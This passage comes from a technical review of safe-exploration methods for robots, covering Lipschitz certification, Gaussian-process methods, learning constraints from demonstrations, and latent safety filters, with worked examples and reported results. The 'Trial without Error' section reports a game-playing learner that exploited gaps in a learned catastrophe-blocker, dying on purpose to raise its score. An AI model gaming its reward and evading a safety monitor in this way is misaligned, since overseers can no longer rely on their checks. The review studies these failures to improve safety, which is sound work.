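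The robot can then extend the region step by step. Suppose the true score falls by only 0.5 per metre in some direction, so the real limit is 1.2 metres away. The robot tries the push at 0.3 metres, measures a score of 0.45 and certifies another 0.225 metres. Each step covers a quarter of the remaining distance. After ten steps the robot reaches 1.13 metres, and it will never cross the limit.

An approval gives much less information than a score because it implies only that the score was at least 0. The certified radius is then 0 / L, which is zero however small L is. The approved push might have stopped the cup a millimetre from the edge. If the person adds that the push had a margin of at least 0.4, the radius becomes 0.2 metres. Without such a margin, an approval can't guarantee that a neighbouring push is safe, whatever distance or kernel is used. Likewise, a disapproval without a margin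 rules out only the push itself.

### SafeOpt: expanding from a safe start

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which searches for the best of a finite set of options without trying any whose score is below the limit. Because measurements are noisy, SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts every option's score with a standard deviation. The predictions depend on a kernel, which measures how similar two options are, so a measurement of one option is most informative about the options most similar to it.

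In the simplest case, the robot starts out expecting a score of 0, with standard deviation s, and then makes one accurate measurement, y. For an option with kernel similarity k to the measured one, it now predicts a score of k × y, with standard deviation s × √(1 − k²). The table uses y = 0.6 and s = 0.5.

| Similarity to the measured option | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Two standard deviations below the prediction |
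|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.12 |

All three predictions are well above 0, but the lower bound at a similarity of 0.80 is not, so a cautious robot would not try that option yet.

SafeOpt works as follows:

1. It starts with a seed set of options that somebody knows to be safe.
2. It computes an interval for the score of each option. Intervals can only narrow from one round to the next.
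3. It adds every option x′ for which some safe option x has a lower bound ℓ(x) with ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h.
4. Among the safe options, it marks those that could be the best and those where a good result would certify new options.
5. It tries the marked option with the widest interval, updates the model and returns to step 2.

The lower bound for a seed option starts at exactly h, so under step 3 the option certifies only itself, as with a bare approval. But the robot can repeat an approved action and measure its score, which raises the bound. People's approvals could therefore supply the seed set, provided that a sensor measures the margin above h and someone who understands the task supplies L.

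Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and eventually finds a nearly optimal one among those it can reach by safe steps. The theorem assumes that the seed options really are safe, that L is correct, and that the measurement noise is bounded and averages zero. It also assumes a known bound B on how strongly the score varies as judged by the kernel, a quantity called the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS norm). Finally, the intervals must extend √β standard deviations either side of the prediction, where

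β = 2B + 300 × γ × log³(t/δ)

Here t is the number of the trial and γ measures how much t measurements can reveal about the score. Even on the first trial, with B and γ equal to 1 and δ equal to 1 per cent, β is about 29,300, so the intervals extend 171 standard deviations each way. With intervals this wide, the lower bound in the table's example would stay above 0 only for options with a similarity above 0.9999.

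SafeOpt rarely chose an unsafe option in tests. On 100 random functions that matched its assumptions, it was very unlikely to sample below the limit. Sui and colleagues also used it to recommend films from a database of 1,682 titles, with the average rating as the limit, and to choose electrode settings from recordings of 351 spinal stimulations in injured rats. An algorithm that ignored safety soon broke the limit in both tasks, while SafeOpt explored much of the safe region and very rarely recommended a disliked film. Both tasks used recorded data, so a bad choice harmed nobody. For the random functions, the researchers estimated L from other functions of the same kind, which a robot in a new kitchen could not do.

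### Requiring a way back

SafeOpt treats every trial as a fresh start, but a robot has to continue from wherever its last action left it. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives the example of skiers, who avoid a slope into a valley with no lift back out. Similarly, an arm that can only push a cup away from itself may safely move it to the far edge of the table, but any further push could knock it off.

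Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) addressed this with SafeMDP, in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Before the robot may visit a new state, the state has to meet three conditions:

- its score is certainly high enough, by the same rule as in step 3 of SafeOpt;
- the robot can reach it in one action from the states it has already accepted;
- from there, the robot can get back to those states without leaving the certified region.

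The robot chooses the state it is most uncertain about from the accepted states that could help certify others. It takes the shortest safe path there, measures the score and updates its model. If safety depends on the action as well as the state, the method treats each state-action pair as an extra state that the robot passes through, so it can certify the kind of pair that people approve or disapprove of.

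The theorem for SafeMDP covers every state the robot passes through and also guarantees that the robot eventually explores the whole region it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. Besides the assumptions of SafeOpt, it requires that each action has a single, known outcome and that the robot can travel safely between any two states in its starting set. This set can be a single state with an action that leads back to it.

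Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP in simulation on a height map of an area of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees. They set the limit at 25 degrees, which allows a rise of 47 centimetres per metre instead of 58. The safety score depended on the direction of travel, so a move into a crater could count as safe even if the rover could not get back out. In 525 rounds the rover explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and attempted no unsafe move.

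When the algorithm ran without the requirement to return, the rover soon got stuck. Without the slope limit, it crossed the rim of the crater and later attempted an unsafe move. A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move. When the rover visited the most uncertain safe places, whether or not they could extend the certified region, it stayed safe but explored little.

The theorem does not cover this success. The researchers fixed β at 2, so the intervals extended only about 1.4 standard deviations, and they certified moves from the model's lower bounds without using L. They explain that the theorem's values for β are very conservative, and that they chose theirs to aim for safety in each round rather than over the whole run. They also had to tune the model to this terrain. The experiment is good evidence for the requirement to return, but not for the theorem's guarantee.

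Real actions often have more than one possible outcome. Turchetta and colleagues reply that uncertainty about the environment can go into the safety score instead of the transitions. Their rover's movement model treats Mars as flat, so every move succeeds, and the unknown heights affect only the score. This works for slopes but not for a cup that sometimes slides further than expected. If each push has a 99 per cent chance of going as planned, a 50-push return path has only a 61 per cent chance. The robot could plan a new route after a bad push, but only if the cup had stopped somewhere certified as safe.

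### When L or the norm is wrong

The certified radius is only as reliable as the value of L. In the example where the real limit is 1.2 metres away, the score falls by 0.5 per metre. If the designer guesses an L of 0.4, the robot certifies everything within 1.5 metres of its first measurement, including pushes up to 0.3 metres beyond the limit. If the designer guesses 8, the robot stays safe but covers only 0.57 metres in ten steps.

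The Gaussian process adds a second constant that is even harder to know. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that every SafeOpt implementation they know of replaced the theoretical intervals with a rule of thumb, such as two or three standard deviations, and so lost the guarantee. To test whether this matters, they generated a function and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times for each way of setting the intervals. They set L slightly above the function's steepest slope, so L was correct in every run.

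| How they set the intervals | Runs with an unsafe trial, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 2,862 |
| A newer formula, with too small a value for the norm | 1,338 |
| The same formula, with the true norm | 0 |

With the newer formula, they had allowed a failure probability of 1 per cent, or about 100 runs. In the second row they used a norm of 2.5, but the true value was apparently 10. A correct L did not prevent these failures because SafeOpt subtracts L × d from a lower bound, and that bound was sometimes already too high. The third row supports the theory, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to work out the norm from what engineers usually know about a machine. Guessing a very large norm doesn't solve the problem either, because the intervals may become so wide that the robot cannot explore at all.

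Their remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. If a trial of x gives the reading y, and no reading is ever wrong by more than E, the robot certifies x′ when

y − E − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h

The method now uses the Gaussian process only to choose which certified options to try, so a poor model wastes trials without causing unsafe ones. If L and E are correct and the starting options are safe, the guarantee holds with certainty instead of with high probability.

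These constants are also easier to interpret. L is a limit on how fast the score can change, and Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers could obtain it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended LoSBO to several safety limits at once and used it to tune the steering controller of a self-driving car, testing each setting for one lap of a test track. They improved the controller both in simulation and on a real test vehicle, and the car never left the track or broke any other safety limit. This is the best practical evidence for certification, though it concerns a controller with a few adjustable numbers and a safe setting to start from.

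The robot cannot simply learn L as it goes because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, estimating L takes measurements, and each of these must already be safe. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) notes that an accurate L may be hard to compute in real applications and describes a version that works without L, certifying options from the model's lower bounds alone. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) had already modified SafeOpt in this way for small four-rotor helicopters. This approach depends entirely on the intervals, and therefore on the norm.

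Another option is to estimate the norm from data, as *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) does, with a proven safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. The paper also describes L as about as hard to estimate as the norm. For pushing a cup, L still seems the better choice, because basic mechanics limits how much further a slightly longer push can move the cup, and nothing comparable limits the norm.

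### Hazards without a gradual warning

Turchetta and colleagues concede that, without prior knowledge, no method can keep a robot safe if the safety score can change abruptly, as approval does at the edge of the cup table. The usual response is to choose a score that changes gradually as the robot approaches failure. The rover's score was the difference in height between two squares, which changed steadily as the ground became steeper, long before the rover would have failed to climb.

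For the cup, a suitable score is its distance from the edge after a push. Each extra centimetre of push reduces this distance by one centimetre, so L is 1. Suppose the cup stands 10.5 centimetres from the edge and a person has approved a 10-centimetre push. That push leaves 0.5 centimetres, so the robot can certify pushes of between 9.5 and 10.5 centimetres. It rightly refuses the 11-centimetre push, to which the Gaussian kernel earlier gave a 0.87 probability of being good. But it also refuses a 9-centimetre push, which is safer than the approved one, because the Lipschitz condition does not specify in which direction the score improves. After trying a 9.5-centimetre push, which leaves one centimetre, the robot can certify the 9-centimetre push too.

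However, the robot needs a sensor that can locate the edge. With such a sensor, a designer could forbid pushes over the edge directly, and the person's approval would add little. Approval is most useful for hazards that no sensor measures, such as hot coffee in the cup, but the robot has no score for these. A hazard can also invalidate L without affecting the sensor. If part of the table is wet, a push one centimetre longer may send the cup sliding ten centimetres further.

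### Many dimensions

A fixed radius covers a smaller share of a space as the number of dimensions grows, much as a grid needs more cells to fill it. The table shows the share of a one-metre cube that one measurement at its centre can certify within a radius of 0.3 metres.

| Dimensions | Share certified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 7 | 0.1% |
| 20 | about one part in a trillion |

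SafeOpt also has to search a list of every option. With 50 values per dimension, as in the test on random functions, two dimensions give 2,500 options and seven give about 780 billion. Fiedler and colleagues developed a variant of LoSBO that searches without a list and suits problems with a moderate number of dimensions. The variant saves computation but does not enlarge the certified region.

But the robot may not need a large region. To carry a cup across a room, it only has to certify the next step of one useful path, and it can take a new measurement after each step. A designer can also measure distance only in the quantities that affect safety. If the cup's position on the table is all that matters, the problem has two dimensions, however many joints the arm has. The certificate can then be wrong if the designer omits a quantity that affects safety. If the designer leaves out the height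 of the gripper, for example, two arm positions can be at distance zero even though one of them knocks over a lamp.

### Safe regions from demonstrations

When nobody can express safety as a number, a person may still be able to show the robot some safe behaviour. These demonstrations contain no failures, and the robot cannot tell whether the person avoided a place because it was dangerous or because they had no reason to go there.

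Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. Their method, CoCoRL, learns a convex safe set from demonstrations without requiring the demonstrators' reward to be known, and provides safety guarantees, according to Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. A set is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members.

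It is reasonable to assume convexity when safety means keeping average harm below a limit. If one way of clearing a table causes an average of two spills a month and another causes four, a robot that tosses a coin each time to choose between them causes an average of three. If up to five is acceptable, so is this mixture, even though nobody has demonstrated it. The argument doesn't extend to averaging the movements themselves. If one demonstration passes a lamp on the left and another passes it on the right, their average goes through the lamp. A limit on the average also permits some failures, which may be acceptable for spills but not for injuries.

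Demonstrations can reveal a boundary if the robot knows what the demonstrator was trying to do. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) assumes that demonstrators take a short, smooth path. Under that assumption, a path that bends for no reason the robot knows of must be touching an unknown obstacle at the bend, which also indicates which way the obstacle's surface faces. The paper's algorithm, GP-ACL, fits a Gaussian process to these contact points and samples several plausible obstacles from it. It then finds the places on their surfaces where uncertainty is highest. For each place, it chooses a start and a goal whose shortest connecting path should touch the obstacle there, and requests a demonstration between them.

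The researchers compared this with requesting demonstrations between random points. They checked how often each method correctly labelled a point as safe or unsafe.

| Simulated machine | Obstacle | GP-ACL | Random requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle | first shape | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled vehicle | second shape | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled vehicle | third shape | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | hourglass | 99.19% | 94.23% |

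Qiu and colleagues' percentages for the quadcopter come from 27,000 test points, so GP-ACL mislabelled about 220 points and the random method about 1,560. These totals include both safe points labelled unsafe, which restrict the robot unnecessarily, and unsafe points labelled safe, which could cause a collision. Qiu and colleagues also tested a seven-jointed arm, in simulation and on hardware, and report that GP-ACL was again more accurate. They give no percentages for the arm because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample, so we don't know how accurate GP-ACL is in the kind of space a robot arm needs.

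The demonstrations in these experiments came from a program that solved for a short path, so they automatically satisfied the assumption. A person might walk round an empty patch of floor out of habit, and the algorithm would infer an obstacle there. That mistake is harmless, but the algorithm may also miss an obstacle that no demonstrated path has touched. The method also proposes start and goal points with as little as a 55 per cent probability of being safe, or 30 per cent in one of its searches. A demonstrator who knows where the obstacle is can refuse an unsafe point, but a robot that acted alone on these probabilities would often hit something.

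Papadopoulos and Vouros instead make the robot wary of anything unlike the demonstrations. In their method, SafeQIL, a network learns to estimate the probability φ that a state comes from the demonstrations. The less familiar a state is, the more the robot's reward there gives way to a penalty of log φ, which is about −0.1 when φ is 0.9 and −4.6 when φ is 0.01. SafeQIL also discourages the robot from valuing an action in an unfamiliar state above the demonstrated action in the most similar familiar state. (The printed formula picks the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, but the text describes it as the closest.)

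The recorded demonstrations come from a person who completed each of four simulated tasks 40 times by keyboard without breaking any safety rule. The learner knew the task's reward but not the rules. The table compares SafeQIL with the same kind of learner without safety measures. Cost measures rule violations, and the person's cost was 0 in every task.

| Task | Cost without safety measures | Cost with SafeQIL | Reward without safety measures | Reward with SafeQIL | Person's reward |
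|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circling within boundaries | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced violations by 30 to 92 per cent across the four tasks, but it still committed far more than the person did. In three of the tasks, it also earned less than half of the person's reward. The method discourages unfamiliar states but does not forbid them, so even a perfect estimate of φ would not let it certify an action as safe.

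The experiments also provide little evidence that the similarity search makes the robot safer. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed it in the first task, the average cost fell slightly, from 34.2 to 30.3, although the results varied much more between the three training runs. Using up to eight times as many demonstrations generally worsened the balance between reward and safety, probably because the person had changed how they did the task between recording sessions, so similar states came with conflicting examples. The researchers also warn that φ may be unreliable in states far from the demonstrations, where the robot has nothing else to rely on.

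## Avoiding states that resemble known failures, and asking for help

Papadopoulos and Vouros made a robot cautious in states unlike those a person had demonstrated. A robot can also avoid states that resemble known failures, which means extending people's disapprovals to similar states instead of their approvals. If the robot extends a disapproval too far, it refuses a harmless push and loses some time, but if it doesn't extend it far enough, the cup falls. The hardest case is a failure unlike any known one, where the robot needs either a cautious default or a person to ask.

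### A classifier that takes over from the person

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) is an early test that is now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still face the problems it exposed. A person watched a learner play Atari games and blocked every catastrophic action before it took effect. After four and a half hours, a neural network trained on these decisions, the Blocker, took over. The researchers set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting some false alarms.

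Each game had one designated kind of catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, deaths continued at about one per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight.

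The Road Runner learner had more ways to die, and dying could raise its score. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for 16 million frames. Then the learner learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote to kill it. Those screens looked different from the training examples, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to prevent these deaths. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the network. This reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero.

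Penalties alone did not work either, because a learner that lost points for catastrophes but could still cause them never stopped causing them. In Pong, even after a learner had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten, apparently because the network forgot what it had learned. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place permanently.

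To estimate the human effort, the researchers multiplied the time per judgement by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed for training. For Pong this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the learner became careful, only about one observation in 100,000 showed an attempted catastrophe. Collecting 120 examples from such a learner would take 110 days, so examples of failure take more human time to collect as a robot becomes safer.

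### Measuring the distance to flagged failures

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a warning system that can be built from as few as 25 failures. A person watches the robot, possibly in simulation, and stops each run when it first looks unsafe. The system stores the states in which the person stopped the robot, and later gives a warning whenever the current state is within a distance r of a stored one.

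Conformal prediction sets r so that, on average, the system misses no more than a chosen share of future failures. This holds for any measure of distance, but a poor one causes more false alarms. If the measure ignored the cup's position on the table, for example, r would have to be so large that the alarm sounded almost everywhere.

Feldman and colleagues also used the warnings to trigger a backup controller, which made a small helicopter safer in 30 test flights. But the guarantee covers only failures of the controller that the person watched, and a robot that changes course after a warning may reach states that the original controller never visited.

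### Looking ahead before acting

A warning is useful only if the robot still has time to act on it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced latent safety filters, which look ahead using a world model. This is a network that encodes camera images as latent representations and predicts the next representation for each action. A classifier gives each representation z a margin ℓ(z), which is positive when the state is acceptable and negative when it is a failure. The filter then learns a safety value:

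V(z) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(z) + γ × min( ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) )

With γ close to 1, V is roughly the lowest margin the robot will pass through if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If the safest sequence of actions has margins of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, V is about 0.2. If every sequence includes a margin of −0.1 or less, V is negative and failure is unavoidable. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and checks its V. If V is too low, the filter replaces the action with one from a fallback policy trained to keep V high.

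The original filter learns during training what counts as failure, so a robot trained to keep objects out of one corner of a table needs a new classifier and a new filter to keep them out of a different corner.

### AnySafe: a picture of what to avoid

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, removed this restriction by defining failure as resemblance to a picture that the user supplies while the robot is in use. To protect one part of a table, the user shows the robot an image with objects in that part. The failure set is

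F = { z : −sim( P(z), P(z_c) ) ≤ δ }

Here z_c is the encoding of the user's picture and sim is cosine similarity. P is the projector, a small network that shortens an encoding to a list of numbers meant to keep only what matters for the comparison. If δ is −0.8, every state whose similarity to the picture is at least 0.8 counts as a failure.

The user chooses the picture, but the designers decide how similarity to it is measured. Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector on similarity scores computed from the car's position in a simulation and, for a real arm, from the positions of the objects on the table. If a user of the arm supplied a picture of a full coffee cup beside a laptop, this projector would compare the objects' positions but would not have learned to consider whether the cup is full.

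To prepare the filter for any image, the researchers repeatedly draw a random image from the world model's training data and treat it as the failure to avoid. They train the filter entirely on the world model's predictions. The filter learns a value V(z; z_c) that depends on both the current state and the image, so it needs no retraining when the user supplies a new image.

### Setting the threshold

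AnySafe sets the threshold δ using N held-out pairs of images that a user would regard as showing the same failure. It computes −sim for each pair, sorts the values from smallest to largest, and sets δ to the value in position ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉, where α is the acceptable share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose there are nine pairs, with similarities of 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.62. If α is 0.2, the position is 0.8 × 10, or 8. The eighth smallest value of −sim is −0.80, so the robot must avoid everything with a similarity of 0.80 or more. A tenth pair from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of the ten positions around these nine values, and two of those positions are below 0.80. The measure therefore misses a true match at most 20 per cent of the time.

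If α is 0.1, δ moves to the ninth value and the robot has to avoid everything with a similarity of at least 0.62. An α of 0.05 requires at least 19 pairs, and there are only nine here.

AnySafe applies the same δ to the learned value V, and the filter intervenes when V is at or below δ. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to training a separate filter for that threshold if V is exact. Subtracting a constant from every margin subtracts the same constant from V, so a user can make the robot more or less cautious without retraining.

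### Results with a simulated car and a real arm

The simulated car moves at a constant speed and can only steer. Two images counted as a match if the car's positions in them were within half a metre of each other, and α was 0.005. Agrawal and colleagues compared AnySafe with filters given the car's exact position and heading, and with a latent filter trained for one fixed failure region. To test the fallback policies, they started 250 runs from states where the car could still stay safe.

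| Filter | Region can change | Unsafe states marked safe | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state | no | 3.0% | 96.0% |
| Exact state | yes | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| Images | no | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| AnySafe | yes | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| AnySafe without projector | yes | 48.0% | 83.6% |

The paper calls the third column the false positive rate, and its other figures make sense only if "positive" means safe. AnySafe kept the car safe about as often as the fixed image-based filter, but it marked twice as large a share of unsafe states as safe. It needs a projector because similarity between raw encodings was a poor guide to the car's position, as the last row shows.

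The filter also needs information that the projector discards. When Agrawal and colleagues gave it only projected encodings, 50.4 per cent of runs stayed safe. The projector had learned to compare positions and so ignored the car's heading, which determines where the car will be next. AnySafe therefore uses the projector only to measure resemblance and gives the filter the full encodings.

Changing the calibration data changed how far the car stayed from the failure region. For regions with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, its closest distance to the centre averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. All three averages are outside the regions, but between 19 and 30 of the 250 runs still entered them.

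The researchers tested AnySafe on a real Franka arm that swept small objects across a table with a brush. They recorded 30 runs in which a person swept objects close to a forbidden region, then replayed the movements with the filter switched on. With AnySafe, the objects spent less than 2 per cent of the time closer to the region than the threshold allowed. A set of three fixed filters, each trained for one region, did worse because many of the forbidden regions matched none of the three. In one demonstration, the picture showed a place between two of the regions the fixed filters were trained for, and only AnySafe classified it as unsafe.

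Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that AnySafe is designed only for images like those in the world model's training data, and that it needs many similarity labels. The arm experiment used 300 labelled trajectories for the projector and 4,000 labelled images for calibration. These labels are easy to compute from object positions, but supplying them by hand for spills or breakages would be laborious.

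### What the calibration guarantees

The guarantee covers recall, the share of true matches that the similarity measure recognises, and holds only for pairs like those in the calibration set. It also holds only on average across pictures. If the measure recognises every match for half of the pictures and 80 per cent of matches for the other half, its average recall is 90 per cent. This satisfies an α of 0.1, even though the measure misses one match in five for the more difficult pictures.

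The guarantee does not cover the learned value function, which predicts whether the robot can still avoid the failure. In the car simulation, the similarity measure should have missed at most 0.5 per cent of matches, yet the filter marked 8.2 per cent of unsafe states as safe. The two figures are not directly comparable, because unsafe states include those where the car has not yet reached the region but can no longer avoid it. But the filter is meant to recognise such states in time. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the gap and assume that errors in the value function are small.

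A filter can meet a guarantee on its own decisions and still have a serious weakness. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball rolling through a maze with one block in a random position. The block was visible in the camera images, but the ball's position and speed sensors gave no information about it. They calibrated three filters to accept no more than 2 per cent of hazardous actions on average. The last column gives the share of reachable goals that a planner reached with each filter. Without a filter, it reached 72 per cent.

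| Encoding used by the filter | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2 per cent limit to within sampling error. But the first missed 15.3 per cent of the hazards caused by the block, because the world model's encoding contained almost no information about the block. Its average miss rate stayed low because most hazards had other causes. AnySafe's projector also works on the encoding of a world model trained without safety labels, so it could not recover a hazard that the encoding had lost. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had likewise found, in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable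 Safety Constraints?*, that latent filters can become unsafe when the encoding lacks the relevant feature.

Mootz and colleagues also measured how overcautious a poor encoding makes a filter. They grouped recorded actions into cells with similar encodings and similar pushes. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to block the hazard. About 96 per cent of safe actions shared a cell with a hazard under the world model's encoding, compared with about 45 per cent under the separate encoder. This is strong evidence that the choice of encoding matters more than the calibration, although it comes from one maze and one world model.

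### When a state resembles nothing known

A filter that blocks only states resembling known failures usually allows unfamiliar states, because they seldom resemble those failures. The Road Runner learner exploited this default. Gaussian-process certification instead forbids every action that earlier measurements cannot certify.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, combined the two approaches in a filter called UNISafe, which avoids known failures and treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. They noticed that world models can wrongly predict a safe outcome for an unfamiliar action. In one simulation, a car drove into a region missing from the training data, and the model predicted that it would jump back to a familiar, safe place. The predicted state looked normal, so the filter has to check whether the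 step that led there was familiar.

UNISafe trains several networks to predict the next encoding and measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the step counts as a failure, because the margin becomes

min( ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u) )

where κ is a positive constant. With ℓ at 0.5, κ at 1, ε at 1.0 and u at 1.4, the margin is −0.4, even though the state itself looks safe.

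Conformal prediction also sets ε, but it uses only familiar data because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar data. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filter flags familiar steps by mistake, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each row gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

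| What the filter treats as failure | Succeeded | Failed | Did not finish | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Anything unlike past successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar steps (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, but also counting random variation as unfamiliar | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

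UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. With a broader definition of "unfamiliar" (last row), failures fell by another two percentage points, but the share of unfinished runs rose from 8 to 28 per cent.

Disagreement between networks is also an unreliable sign of error, because networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch to a simulated track, and the car moved 1.5 times as fast there as in training. UNISafe's networks continued to agree, and the car crashed. In a simulated task with a robot arm, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate when the researchers disturbed the world model, but it flagged so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

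Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows next. The filter keeps a radius q based on recent prediction errors and uses the lowest safety value within that distance of the predicted state. If the errors grow, q grows and the filter intervenes earlier. With their settings, each error larger than q lowers a tolerance by 0.04, which increases q, and each step without such an error raises the tolerance by 0.01. These changes balance out when one error in five exceeds q.

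They also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to use a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed camera images, the method prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. But, as Cao and Bansal acknowledge, the method only reacts to prediction errors, so it does not help when the first visible error is the cup falling. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes a filter that prepares for such errors by training against disturbed predictions, with limits on the disturbances set from 200 held-out runs.

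### Choosing when to ask

The robot can also ask a person for help instead of allowing or forbidding everything unfamiliar. Active AMPS asked whenever a state had no approved action, but with camera images it would have to ask almost all the time. Saunders and colleagues suggested that a person could take breaks while the robot stayed in familiar regions and return when it approached a new one. They added that the rule for calling the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is as hard as the original problem.

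In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) look for the states where the robot would learn most from feedback. Their robot groups states by their features, asks about a few from each group, and scores each group by how far the answers contradict what it had learned. It then asks more questions about the groups with higher scores. For example, if three groups score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the robot divides 20 questions into 12, 6 and 2. It also chooses the form of feedback, such as approval, a correction or a demonstration, based on how informative it is, how much effort it takes and how likely the person is to respond.

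In four simulated tasks, this method caused no more unwanted damage than the alternatives. In one, a robot crossed a city while trying not to damage grass. Its routes had an average cost of 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored the grass and 51 for one that knew all the penalties from the start. The tests used simulated or recorded feedback instead of a person answering questions, and the method assumes that every answer is immediate and correct.

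Generalising the answers was also easy. In a task about not breaking vases, the robot learned from only two features, whether a vase was present and whether the floor was carpeted. Only three combinations of these were valid, so a few answers covered every state. The robot begins by assuming all its actions are harmless, which is reasonable while it is only asking questions but dangerous if it acts before asking about the relevant group of states.

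Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied the theoretical limits of asking for help. An agent faces a series of situations and in each one can either act or ask a mentor what to do. It succeeds only if it avoids catastrophe every time, so its overall chance of success is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each situation.

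Plaut and colleagues assume that advice carries over between similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a in situation x, and let π(x) be the mentor's action there. Then

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

This is a form of the Lipschitz condition, applied to the loss of safety from using advice for x′ in situation x.

They prove that this assumption is not enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. This could happen, for example, if new situations keep arising in regions where old advice is too far away to help. The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour also belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn. The agent then asks for help at a rate that approaches zero over time, as does its extra risk compared with the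 mentor. The agent does not need to know L, but some representation of its situation must satisfy the inequality. A representation based on the cup's position would again need a large L at the edge of the table.

### Hazards nobody has listed

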